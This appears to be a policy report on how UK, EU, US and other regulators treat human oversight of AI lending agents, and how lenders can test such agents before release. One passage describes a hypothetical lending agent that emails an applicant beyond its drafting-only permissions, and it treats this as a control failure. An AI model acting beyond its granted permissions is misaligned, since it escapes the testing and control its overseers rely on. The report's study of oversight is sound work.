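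Such an explanation would show the loan applicant that the lender had used the wrong income figure. Her debt payments would be $1,800 a month, so she would have met the 40% limit with a monthly income of $4,500, and she normally earns $5,200.

### The UK's statutory test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since rewritten Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Since February 5, 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The lending agent profiles applicants because it evaluates their finances to judge whether they can afford a loan.

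The act also changed the legal consequences of the test. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sees the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. Mills & Reeve note that a UK firm can now justify automated decisions by its legitimate interests, which EU law does not allow. When it does so, it must tell people about the decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

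Stricter limits remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive information such as health or trade union membership. The lending agent could trigger these limits unexpectedly, because a payslip can show sick pay or union dues. If the agent uses that information, the lender needs explicit consent or another narrow ground to issue a solely automated refusal.

For most UK loans, the lender may let the agent refuse applicants without a reviewer if it provides the safeguards. This could serve an applicant better than a reviewer's ten-second signature, because a lender that classes the refusal as automated has to tell her so and give her access to a person. If the lender wrongly treats the signature as meaningful involvement, she may never learn she has these rights.

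### What the ICO would count as meaningful

The ICO published draft guidance on the new test on March 31, 2026. Its *What is ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, starts with whether the system makes a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant and whether it is solely automated. The ICO advises firms to consider these questions together, because a firm that misidentifies the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong point. In one example, an insurer infers from drivers' social media posts whether they are safe and bases their premiums on the score. The ICO treats this as automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved.

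A system that only applies a simple rule that a person has set may not be making a decision of its own. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. The lender's 40% debt limit is different because the lending agent has to work out what counts as the applicant's income before it can apply the limit, and it made its error in that step.

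Automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the ICO's examples of a significant effect. Freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be another. For human involvement in such decisions to be meaningful, the draft sets out five criteria. The person should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
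- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The hurried underwriter acts in time, before the letter goes out, has the authority to change the decision, and may have had the training. But she barely assesses the decision and ignores the data behind it, so her approval would probably not count as human involvement.

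Earlier ICO advice supports this reading. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes how the ICO advised firms to monitor for reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Such reviewers' decisions could effectively count as solely automated. The ICO also wanted reviewers to feel confident that nobody would penalize them for overriding the system.

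In the draft, the ICO expects the reviewer to apply its criteria to every decision and says spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. Suppose the lender uses triggers to send 500 of its 5,000 monthly files to an underwriter. The other 4,500 decisions would be solely automated. The lender could still do this, but would have to provide the safeguards for those 4,500. The act covers both favorable and adverse decisions because its test for private firms is whether a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect.

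Release review would not help the lender pass the test either. The ICO says that designing or building a system is not meaningful involvement, because it happens long before the system makes decisions about real people. The same reasoning applies to a committee that reads 500 test letters in March, since the committee cannot change the letter the applicant receives in June.

Reviewing a decision after a complaint does not make the original decision a human one. In another of the ICO's examples, a bank's system automatically decides whether to offer customers higher credit limits, and a person reviews a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO concludes that these decisions lack meaningful human involvement.

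The ICO's positive example is less helpful for the loan underwriter's case, which depends on what the review involves. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly been late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement but doesn't say whether the manager, for example, asked the employee about a train strike or only confirmed that the count was correct.

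### Agents and the unfinished guidance

In October 2026, the ICO asked for evidence on how firms manage AI agents and set out its current expectations. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), it wants firms to apply the test across the whole workflow, since human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful. For example, an underwriter could correct an applicant's income figure early on, and the agent could then misread her debts and refuse her without anyone seeing the result. Early checks like those the European Banking Authority official wanted may make the decision more accurate, but would not by themselves make it a human decision in UK law.

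It is hard to tell how many UK financial decisions would pass the test. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 75% of financial firms used AI and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decisions. Only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous. The survey therefore counted many systems with some human role as automated decision-making, but the legal definition excludes systems with meaningful human involvement. The share that falls under the law depends on the quality of the human review, which the survey figures don't measure.

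The ICO also observes that many organizations label their systems "decision support", and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because people remain involved. This inference is weak because some of those people may be approving recommendations at a glance. The ICO itself found in its recruitment research, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision making mean for AI*, that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions.

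The draft criteria could still change. The consultation closed on May 29, 2026 (ICO, 2026), and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gave that summer as the expected date for the final guidance. The ICO later rescheduled the guidance for winter. It had apparently still not appeared by November 13, when ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

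Since May 2026, the ICO has had a legal duty to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform the code, which Mondaq doesn't expect to take effect until 2027. Courts will then have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which would give the ICO's view of a token signature more weight than it has in a draft.

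The 2025 act also contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" the outcome. The hurried underwriter would pass this test because she had that opportunity, even though she didn't use it. The test for lenders depends instead on her involvement in the decision.

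### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems directly, and its duties still apply when a person makes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, setting their credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. The entry on creditworthiness excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The lending agent is therefore on the list, but an agent that only holds suspicious payments probably isn't.

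The act exempts some systems that perform preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. The lending agent profiles people, so this exemption doesn't cover it, even if it only prepares work for an underwriter. Similarly, according to National Law Review, a hiring system may be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, particularly when the system makes recommendations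 for human decisions.

A separate article requires the deployer, here the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. A lender that builds an agent on another company's language model and puts that agent into service under its own name will probably be both provider and deployer.

Article 14 may do little to prevent the ten-second approval. The provider could show the payslips beside the letter, explain the agent's limits, include an override button and warn about automation bias. The underwriter would then be able to oversee the agent effectively, but she could still approve the refusal without looking, even after training on automation bias. The lender would face more legal risk under its own duty to support her, especially if it set a quota that left ten seconds for each file.

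The applicant also has a right under the act to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly and adversely affects her. This right covers decisions a lender makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if they aren't solely automated, so she would still have it if an underwriter signed the refusal.

The AI Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to apply to credit from August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed them, and National Law Review gives the new date as December 2, 2027. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR is an EU lender's main legal reason, apart from financial regulation, to make the underwriter's review meaningful.

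### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US lenders must explain a credit refusal whether a person or an AI agent made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It cannot say only that the applicant failed its internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score.

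The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered. When a person judges the application, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that this person "actually reviewed". The hurried underwriter reviewed only a draft letter, so the lender would struggle to say which of those factors she reviewed if it presented her as the decision-maker. If the lender admits that the agent decided, the reasons must describe the factors the agent considered.

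In the running example, both approaches lead to the same reason because the agent refused the loan over income. The problem would be worse if the agent had written a plausible letter that did not match its calculation, such as refusing the loan because of the applicant's debts but citing the length of her employment. An underwriter who read only the letter would then approve a false statement of reasons, and the lender would have violated the rule even if the refusal was justified.

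An accurate notice may not reveal a mistake. The lender might write that the applicant's income was insufficient for the amount of credit she requested, a reason listed on the government's sample form. Because that was the agent's reason, the notice could comply even though the agent had the wrong income. The commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the notice need not mention the $4,100 average. The applicant knows to ask about her income, but Regulation B gives her no right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

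### California's definition

California comes closer to the European approach. In 2025, its privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, including whether to provide or deny financial or lending services, must comply from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Businesses must tell people about the technology before using it, explain it on request and generally let them opt out. In some cases, they can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

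California's regulation itself defines human involvement, which makes its test more specific than the wording of the GDPR or the UK act. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output. She must review and analyze it, along with any other information relevant to the decision, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis.

The underwriter would probably fail this test because she didn't analyze the payslips, which are relevant to a decision about income. The definition has no exception for a reviewer who could have opened them but didn't. If the rules applied, the lender would count as using automated decision-making technology despite her signature.

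The rules will not apply to most consumer loans, even though lending is on California's list of significant decisions. The state's privacy law exempts personal information that a firm handles under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That normally includes the income and debt figures a lender collects for a personal loan. The exemption covers the information, not the whole company, so the same lender may have to follow the rules when it uses an agent to screen job applicants.

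### No minimum time or detection rate

None of these laws, rulings or guidelines sets a minimum time for reviewing a file, the number of files a lender should recheck to test its reviewers, or the share of an agent's errors those reviewers should catch. Article 14 of the AI Act generally requires two people to verify a match from remote biometric identification, but it has no equivalent for credit. The ICO demands that someone review every decision, so a lender can't make all its decisions count as human by reviewing only a sample.

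A minimum review time would be easy to evade. If the law required two minutes per file, an underwriter could open the application and answer her email until the time was up. Two minutes might also be too long for an applicant with steady pay and no debts, and too short for a seasonal worker with four employers.

A minimum detection rate would be more informative than these tests, which mostly concern the reviewer's powers and conduct rather than her results. Suppose one team of underwriters opens every payslip, takes notes and catches 5 of the agent's 100 monthly errors. Another team works faster, records less and catches 60. The first team could more easily show that it met the ICO's criteria or California's definition, although the second protects far more applicants. The EDPS comes closer to measuring results when it calls oversight meaningful only if it improves decisions, but it supervises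 EU institutions, not private lenders.

The 2025 act lets UK ministers make the test more precise through regulations, subject to approval by Parliament, that describe cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. For example, they could specify that an underwriter who refuses a loan without opening the applicant's documents has not been meaningfully involved.

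## What financial supervisors ask of banks and brokers

Financial supervisors could go further than these laws, because they can inspect a lender's files without waiting for an applicant to complain. An examiner could ask how many of the lending agent's errors the underwriters caught last quarter, and how the lender knows. But most of what supervisors have published about AI agents so far is advice, and they appear to have set no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

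In the United States, the OCC supervises national banks, while state authorities supervise state banks jointly with the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In this section, the lender in the running example is a national bank, except in discussions of another country's rules.

### The gap in the model risk guidance

The three federal bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the model guidance they issued in April 2026, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, says these systems were excluded because they are novel and changing rapidly.

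Under this scope, the guidance can cover some steps in a loan refusal and not others. If the lender uses a statistical credit score, the guidance applies to the score. It doesn't apply to the debt ratio, because the regulators excluded simple arithmetic. They also excluded fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, such as a rule that stops a file when average pay differs from stated income by more than 10%. The agent that chose the wrong income figure is also outside the guidance, so a lender could comply fully without ever examining that choice.

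The exclusion relieves the lender of few obligations and mainly deprives it of a reference, because the guidance is mild even for the models it covers. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC says a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply.

Banks must still manage the risks of their agents. The software vendor Cutover quotes the guidance as saying that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for systems outside the guidance's scope. An opinion article in American Banker predicted that examiners would still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents, and who challenges the results. For about six months, banks had to guess what answers would satisfy examiners.

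### The OCC's four tiers

On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these questions. It applies to examinations of national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). It doesn't bind these institutions, and according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves.

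The main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The OCC suggests rating each use by those consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system, and the degree of human oversight. Steptoe lists seven factors in the rating: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how explainable the output is, and where the system came from. According to the National Law Review, the OCC prescribes no formula for combining these factors and no fixed controls for each tier.

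The tiers below are illustrations for examiners, with examples from Crowell & Moring.

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own, with high impact and little chance of reversal | Real-time credit decisions, autonomous payments, release of fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision, with a human on the loop | AI-assisted underwriting, messages to customers that an agent initiates, handling of money-laundering alerts |
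| 3, moderate | Supports a reversible decision, with a mandatory human in the loop and limited data sensitivity | Document summaries for credit memos, research |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and has no exposure to customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools, general questions from employees |

If the lending agent refuses applicants by itself within seconds, it belongs in Tier 1. If it recommends a decision and an underwriter decides, it matches the Tier 2 example of AI-assisted underwriting. The lender would have a weak argument for Tier 3 on the grounds that a person must approve every letter, because payslips are sensitive and a refusal is hard to reverse once the applicant has borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

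The lender would have a better case for Tier 3 if the agent only summarized payslips for the underwriter and made no recommendation. But if she relied on a summary that misstated the applicant's income as $4,100, the result could be the same refusal. The rating should therefore depend on whether she also sees the payslips.

Because human oversight affects the rating, a bank has an incentive to overstate that oversight. The ten-second approval keeps the lending agent out of Tier 1, even though in practice the agent makes the decision. Crowell & Moring warn that banks may have to substantiate the oversight on which their ratings rely. An examiner should therefore look at how the underwriters work before accepting the tier, because the tier influences how much scrutiny the agent gets afterward.

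The OCC also takes permissions into account. It puts general code assistance in Tier 4, but moves it to Tier 2 when the tool helps change internal code or access to data. For example, if an engineer used an AI coding assistant to rewrite the rule that calculates income, a mistake could affect all 5,000 applicants a month, even though the assistant would never be given an application. Crowell & Moring note that in May 2026 New York's financial regulator suggested that secure programming may include extra testing and human oversight of AI-written code before it goes live.

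The fraud example shows that the tiers capture the bank's losses better than its customers'. Releasing a hold is in Tier 1, presumably because the bank may never recover money it pays to a fraudster. The examples don't include placing a hold, although a customer who cannot reach her wages might consider that more serious. The list is only illustrative, so an examiner could still rate placing a hold highly for its effect on customers.

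### What makes an approval count

The OCC says a reviewer needs expertise, information, authority and capacity. Capacity is the easiest of the four to check from outside. If two underwriters each have 150 hours a month to review the agent's 5,000 files, they can spend an average of 3.6 minutes on each file. An examiner who knows that a proper income check takes six minutes can conclude, without opening a file, that the underwriters can't be checking income properly every time.

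The National Law Review advises banks to set clear triggers for review and check that reviewers have what they need. For messages to customers, the OCC's suggestions combine automatic limits with human checks. According to Legal 500, they include restricting what an agent may say, requiring verification where the stakes are higher and correcting mistakes promptly. A bank could let its chat agent quote transfer fees only from an approved table and send questions about disputed fees to an employee. That would use less staff time than having employees approve thousands of routine answers a day.

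Crowell & Moring quote the OCC's view that an agent exceeding its permissions can be a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". Suppose the lending agent may only draft letters, but it notices the low payslip and emails the applicant to ask about it. A careful underwriter might have done the same, and the answer would have prevented the wrongful refusal, but an examiner could still treat the email as a control failure under the OCC's framework. This position is sensible because nobody tested what the agent might ask applicants or disclose to them. If the lender wants the agent to send such emails, it can test them in the sandbox and then widen the agent's permissions.

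An examiner can detect such behavior only if the lender records both what the agent was allowed to do and what it did. The National Law Review recommends keeping enough to reconstruct important outputs, including the inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and changes to the system. For the refused applicant, a good log would show that the agent opened three payslips and calculated an average of $4,100. It would also show that the underwriter opened the letter but not the payslips, and approved the refusal ten seconds later.

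The lender may not want such a detailed log, since it would be evidence against the lender in a dispute. A log with only the underwriter's name and the word "approved" would look better and reveal much less. Crowell & Moring say records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight was effective. These records can show that an underwriter sometimes intervenes, but not how many errors she missed. To learn that, the lender would have to recheck some of the files she approved.

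The OCC's framework is itself a small example of the problem. The OCC discloses that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Readers can't tell how carefully the person checked it, so they know about as much as an examiner who sees only the lender's simpler log.

Reviewers also need to know when the system has changed. A bank that buys an agent remains accountable for it, even when the vendor built it on a language model from another company with which the bank has no contract. The National Law Review reports that the OCC encourages banks to consider whether vendors must give advance notice of material changes, and whether the bank can test the system and restrict or end its use. Without notice, a lender cannot repeat its release review before a new model starts reading payslips.

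### What an examiner can do about weak review

An examiner who finds that reviewers spent ten seconds on each approval for a month can raise the matter with the bank's managers. The examiner can also go further and issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal finding of a problem that the bank must correct. New OCC and FDIC standards, in force since November 2, 2026, allow MRAs only for what Crowell & Moring describes as an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law, or an imprudent practice that meets the rule's criteria for material financial risk. An examiner cannot issue an MRA merely because a bank departed from the OCC's framework or might violate a law in the future.

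These standards would make it difficult to issue an MRA over the applicant's rejection. The letter gave the agent's actual reason, insufficient income, so it may well comply with Regulation B. About 100 wrong files a month will probably not threaten the bank's finances. Unless the errors also break another law, such as the ban on discrimination in lending, the examiner may only be able to express concern.

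The examiner would have stronger grounds if the letters gave reasons the agent had not used, since each such letter would violate Regulation B. The grounds would also be stronger if an employee carelessly approved the actions of an agent that makes large payments, because the financial-risk criteria could support an MRA before the bank had lost any money. The current standards therefore make it easier for examiners to act on nominal review when it endangers the bank than when it leads the bank to deny loans to applicants who should have received them.

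The framework could still influence what banks do. Jones Day notes that examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations, and Steptoe advises banks to be ready to show how they approve, test and monitor consequential uses of AI. Both firms sell such advice, but there are other signs that supervisors are interested. Reuters reported in October, according to Crowell & Moring, that all three federal bank regulators were asking banks about their AI controls. In September, state supervisors also published their own framework for examining AI, so a state-chartered lender should expect similar questions.

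### What FINRA asks of brokers

US brokers have older and firmer rules about human review. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, whose rules bind its members. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, creates no new requirements but explains what FINRA thinks firms should consider under the existing rules when they use generative AI.

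FINRA suggests that firms test an AI system before release, checking qualities such as reliability and accuracy, to understand its limits. Once the system is in use, firms could store prompts and outputs, record which version of the model ran and when, and have people regularly check the outputs for errors and bias. If a firm discovered a mistake in June, the version record would help it work out whether the mistake began with a model change in May.

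FINRA is less specific about agents. It lists the risks that they will act without human validation and approval or exceed the authority their user intended. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them.

Some binding rules are more definite. FINRA doesn't supervise personal loans, but suppose the woman with the low payslip applies to a broker for permission to trade options. The broker's AI agent makes the same mistake about her income and recommends rejecting her. Under FINRA's rule on options accounts, a qualified supervisor must approve or disapprove the account in writing, based on facts about the customer's finances and objectives. The broker therefore can't leave the decision to the agent, whereas US credit law doesn't require a lender to have a person decide. The supervisor could still sign after ten seconds,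 but the rule requires her to base her decision on the customer's circumstances.

FINRA's rules on communications fit agents less well. A supervisor must generally approve a written message in advance if it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A message to fewer people needs supervision but not advance approval. An agent that writes a separate answer to each of 10,000 customers might therefore need no approval for any of them, even if it gives all 10,000 the same wrong fee. The distinction made more sense when employees wrote each message themselves, because one person could not repeat a mistake so many times in a month.

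### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final reports

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions are not binding. On June 10, 2026, it published a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which offers financial firms a "menu" of 12 practices. The FSB said it did not intend them as an international standard. One of the practices is human oversight suited to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI.

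The FSB published its final report on October 15, and Infocom's account of it lists the same considerations. The main changes concern agents. In June, the FSB already wanted firms to limit what agents could do and to require human approval for high-risk actions, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. In October, it added the risk-based triggers mentioned earlier, which put more weight on deciding in advance when that approval is necessary. CNA reports that the FSB now considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB also dropped its comparison of agents to "synthetic employees".

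The emphasis on triggers is an improvement because a lender can test a clear trigger, such as the 10% rule on income, before release. If the agent were told to seek approval for high-risk refusals, it would have to judge which refusals are high-risk, and it might judge badly.

A clear trigger for human review can still select the wrong cases. Suppose the agent recommends refusing 2,000 of its 5,000 applicants each month. The lender could send every refusal to an underwriter, or only the 500 files with a gap in income. Under either trigger, the underwriter would see the applicant who took unpaid leave. A lender more concerned about its own losses might instead require approval for loans above $20,000. That trigger is just as clear and also reflects risk, but nobody would look at the applicant's payslips if she wanted $8,000.

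The June draft also defined meaningful oversight. Shankar S, who responded to the consultation as an individual, quotes the definition as requiring "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The OCC's four conditions do not include incentive, but the EDPS's condition of fitting intentions is close to it. An underwriter who gets a bonus for closing files quickly may not meet that condition.

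Shankar S objects that the FSB named the problem of nominal oversight but set no threshold that would prevent it. A firm should have to show, not merely assert, that its governance operated when it made a decision. The objection is fair, although a single threshold would be hard to apply to every kind of financial firm in every country. The FSB could have asked each firm to choose its own measure of success and report the results, which would have suited a voluntary menu.

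The FSB's practices are voluntary, but the law firm Linklaters expects that supervisors may come to use them to assess whether firms are meeting existing obligations. A lender could then have to explain to its national supervisor why its agent refuses thousands of people without any trigger for human approval, even though no law requires such a trigger.

### Singapore and the United Kingdom

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that would apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. It would then apply controls that match the rating, including human oversight.

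It helps to measure how much the lender relies on the agent. The lender relies on it fairly little if the underwriter recalculates income from the payslips, and almost completely if she approves the letter in ten seconds. Both cases look the same on an organization chart, so to rate the agent correctly, the lender would have to observe what its underwriters do.

MAS guidelines are not law, and ignoring them is not an offence, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. A Singaporean lender therefore has more reason to follow them than a US bank has to follow the OCC's framework, which the OCC doesn't expect banks to apply to themselves.

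The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies more on binding rules, though it didn't write them for AI. In September 2025, it said it planned no extra regulations for AI and would use its existing ones. The most relevant is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and monitor the outcomes they receive. The rules on senior managers, discussed earlier, determine who answers for failures.

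The Consumer Duty doesn't require an underwriter to approve each refusal, but it could still help the applicant because the lender has to monitor what happens to people like her. Once complaints show that the agent mishandles unpaid leave, further wrongful refusals are foreseeable, and the lender should correct the agent's instructions. An underwriter's signature on each letter would be a poor defense if the refusals continued. The FCA's rules on assessing creditworthiness would help her less, since they mainly protect people from loans they can't afford.

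Larger UK banks also answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England. Its 2023 statement on model risk applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The statement defines a model broadly enough to include qualitative outputs, whereas the US definition refers to quantitative estimates. A UK bank would therefore find it harder to argue that the lending agent falls outside its model risk management on the grounds that the agent produces a letter instead of a number. Supervisory statements set expectations, not rules, but the Authority can use them when judging whether a bank meets its rules.

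### Who reviews, when and with what evidence

Supervisors differ most on the legal force of what they publish and on what a firm would have to show.

| Source | Status | When a person reviews | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | Guidance that excludes agents | Generally before a model's first use | Validation results |
| OCC framework | Aid to examiners | Before or during an action, depending on its consequences | Logs of the agent's actions, approvals and overrides |
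| FINRA's 2026 report | Guidance on existing rules | At points the firm chooses | Prompts, outputs and model versions |
| FINRA's rules on options accounts | Binding on members | Before the firm opens an account for options trading | A supervisor's written decision |
| FSB practices | Voluntary international guidance | When a trigger set by the firm applies | Documentation of each use and its risk |
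| MAS proposals | Guidelines that can affect a firm's risk assessment | According to the rating of the use | An inventory and risk ratings |
| FCA's Consumer Duty | Binding on firms | At no set point | Data on customers' outcomes |

FINRA's options rule is the most precise about who must review, requiring a supervisor with a particular qualification. The OCC describes the abilities a reviewer needs but lets the bank choose the person. A senior underwriter who knows the policy on unpaid leave would meet the OCC's conditions, and a junior employee with enough training and time might too. An examiner could learn little from job titles alone about which of them is more likely to find the error.

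A lender needs both logs and outcome data. Logs can show that the underwriter did not open the payslips, but a lender that checks only logs may never learn that her decisions were wrong. Outcome data can show that people with unpaid leave are refused too often, but usually only after many of them have borrowed elsewhere. Once the lender has found this pattern, it needs the logs to learn whether the agent's instructions, the underwriter's workload or both allowed it to continue.

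## What sandbox tests show before release

A sandbox test can reveal the mistake about unpaid leave before the lender has refused anyone, whereas logs and outcome data reach the lender only after the agent has affected real people. How much testers learn depends largely on what they decide before the first run.

### Criteria before results

The lender starts by writing down what it is testing and what result would be good enough. The description needs to include more than the language model's name. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test record for a single deployment, meaning one version of a model with its instructions, tools, permissions and operating environment. The paper is a working draft and reports no tests, but it describes the procedure in unusual detail.

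Hsu and colleagues want firms to set minimum results, which they call floors, before any runs. They also keep the floors separate, so that a failed safety floor blocks approval even when average performance is high. The lender might write these:

- The agent uses the correct income in at least 98% of ordinary applications.
- Every reason in a refusal letter matches a reason in the agent's log.
- The agent never contacts an applicant by itself.
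- The agent stops and asks a person whenever a required document is missing.

If the committee saw the results before setting a passing score, it might choose one the agent had already met, such as 95% after seeing a 96%. A single score combining arithmetic and letters could be high because the arithmetic was good on 490 files, even if three letters gave false reasons and each violated Regulation B.

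### Cases with agreed answers

Testers then need applications for which they know the right answer. Suppose they draw 500 past applications at random and add 100 edge cases, such as seasonal workers, people with two employers, people who took unpaid leave, and people whose debt ratio is within a percentage point of the 40% limit. Two experienced underwriters independently decide each case without seeing the agent's answer. If they disagree, a senior colleague decides, or the testers record the right answer as "ask the applicant". The lender's past decisions cannot serve as the answer key because some of them were wrong.

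The lender should report the two groups separately. If the agent gets 10 of the 500 ordinary cases and 20 of the 100 edge cases wrong, the combined error rate of 5% describes neither group. The 2% rate on ordinary cases is an estimate of what will happen after release. The 20% rate on edge cases shows where the agent is weak, but gives little indication of how often such applicants will apply.

Engineers should not see all 600 test applications while they develop the agent. Otherwise they can adjust its instructions until it handles those applications and still not know how it will handle the next one. In a sandbox run by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, banks typically kept about a tenth of their data out of development and used it only for the final evaluation, according to HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025).

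One of those banks had a model that decided whether information found during customer checks was about the customer or someone else. The model could also answer "Not Sure", but that answer was often wrong because the training data contained too few ambiguous examples. The bank added a threshold that sent uncertain cases to compliance experts, and used their decisions to refine the model. A lender whose past files contain few applicants with unpaid leave has the same problem, and will have to write some of its test cases by hand.

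### Pairs that differ in one trait

Testers check for discrimination by making two copies of an application that differ only in a protected trait, such as the applicant's sex. The lending agent reads names on payslips, so changing the first name and title may be enough to indicate a different sex.

An agent can give different answers to the same application, so a few differences between copies that vary only in the applicant's sex don't prove bias. The direction of the differences is more informative. Suppose testers run 200 pairs and the decision differs in 12 of them. If the agent refused the woman in six pairs and the man in six, its decisions are inconsistent but show no sign of favoring either sex. If it refused the woman in 11 of the 12, chance is a poor explanation, because differences that were equally likely to go either way would go against the woman in 11 or more pairs only about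 0.3% of the time.

Paired tests would miss the agent's mistake about unpaid leave because it would lower the income figures for both applicants in a pair equally. But if more women than men take unpaid leave, the mistake would still cause the lender to refuse more women who qualify. To find this, testers have to compare error rates between groups in the ordinary cases. The National Law Review reports that the FCA considers it good practice to test outcomes across different consumer characteristics, though the FCA appears to have published no results from paired tests of a lending agent.

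### The same application, eight times

One correct test run is weak evidence of reliability when an agent's outputs vary. A single correct calculation of an applicant's income could come from an agent that is right 95% of the time or from one that is right half the time. Eight correct runs in a row distinguish the two much better, because the less reliable agent would achieve that only about once in 256 attempts.

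Even an agent with 95% accuracy will often fail a test that requires eight correct runs out of eight. If its runs are independent, its chance of passing is 0.95^8, or about 66%, so a lender using this test will reject it about a third of the time. The lender may want a test this strict for a decision as serious as refusing credit.

Researchers have begun to report results from repeated runs, but *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that benchmarks for agents that operate computers still mostly report single runs. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), researchers ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. The model Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on 40 construction finance tasks, with five runs each. The answers varied even when the testers set temperature, which controls randomness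 in a model's word choice, to zero.

The test closest to banking work is *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), which ran four current models through 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. Half the tasks were single assignments. In the other half, the agent worked with a simulated employee who supplied information, approved actions and changed instructions. An attempt passed only if the agent met every requirement.

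The last column of the table shows how often an agent would succeed on every run if all tasks were equally hard and its runs were independent.

| Test | Agent | Average success on one run | Tasks solved on every run | If runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 47% (20 runs) | Under 0.01% |
| *CFAgentBench* | Best agent | 67% | 38% (5 runs) | 14% |
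| Rupawalla, single assignments | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 32% (8 runs) | 0.8% |
| Rupawalla, single assignments | Gemini 4 Argon | 39% | 0% (8 runs) | 0.05% |
| Rupawalla, with simulated employee | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 8% (8 runs) | 0.1% |

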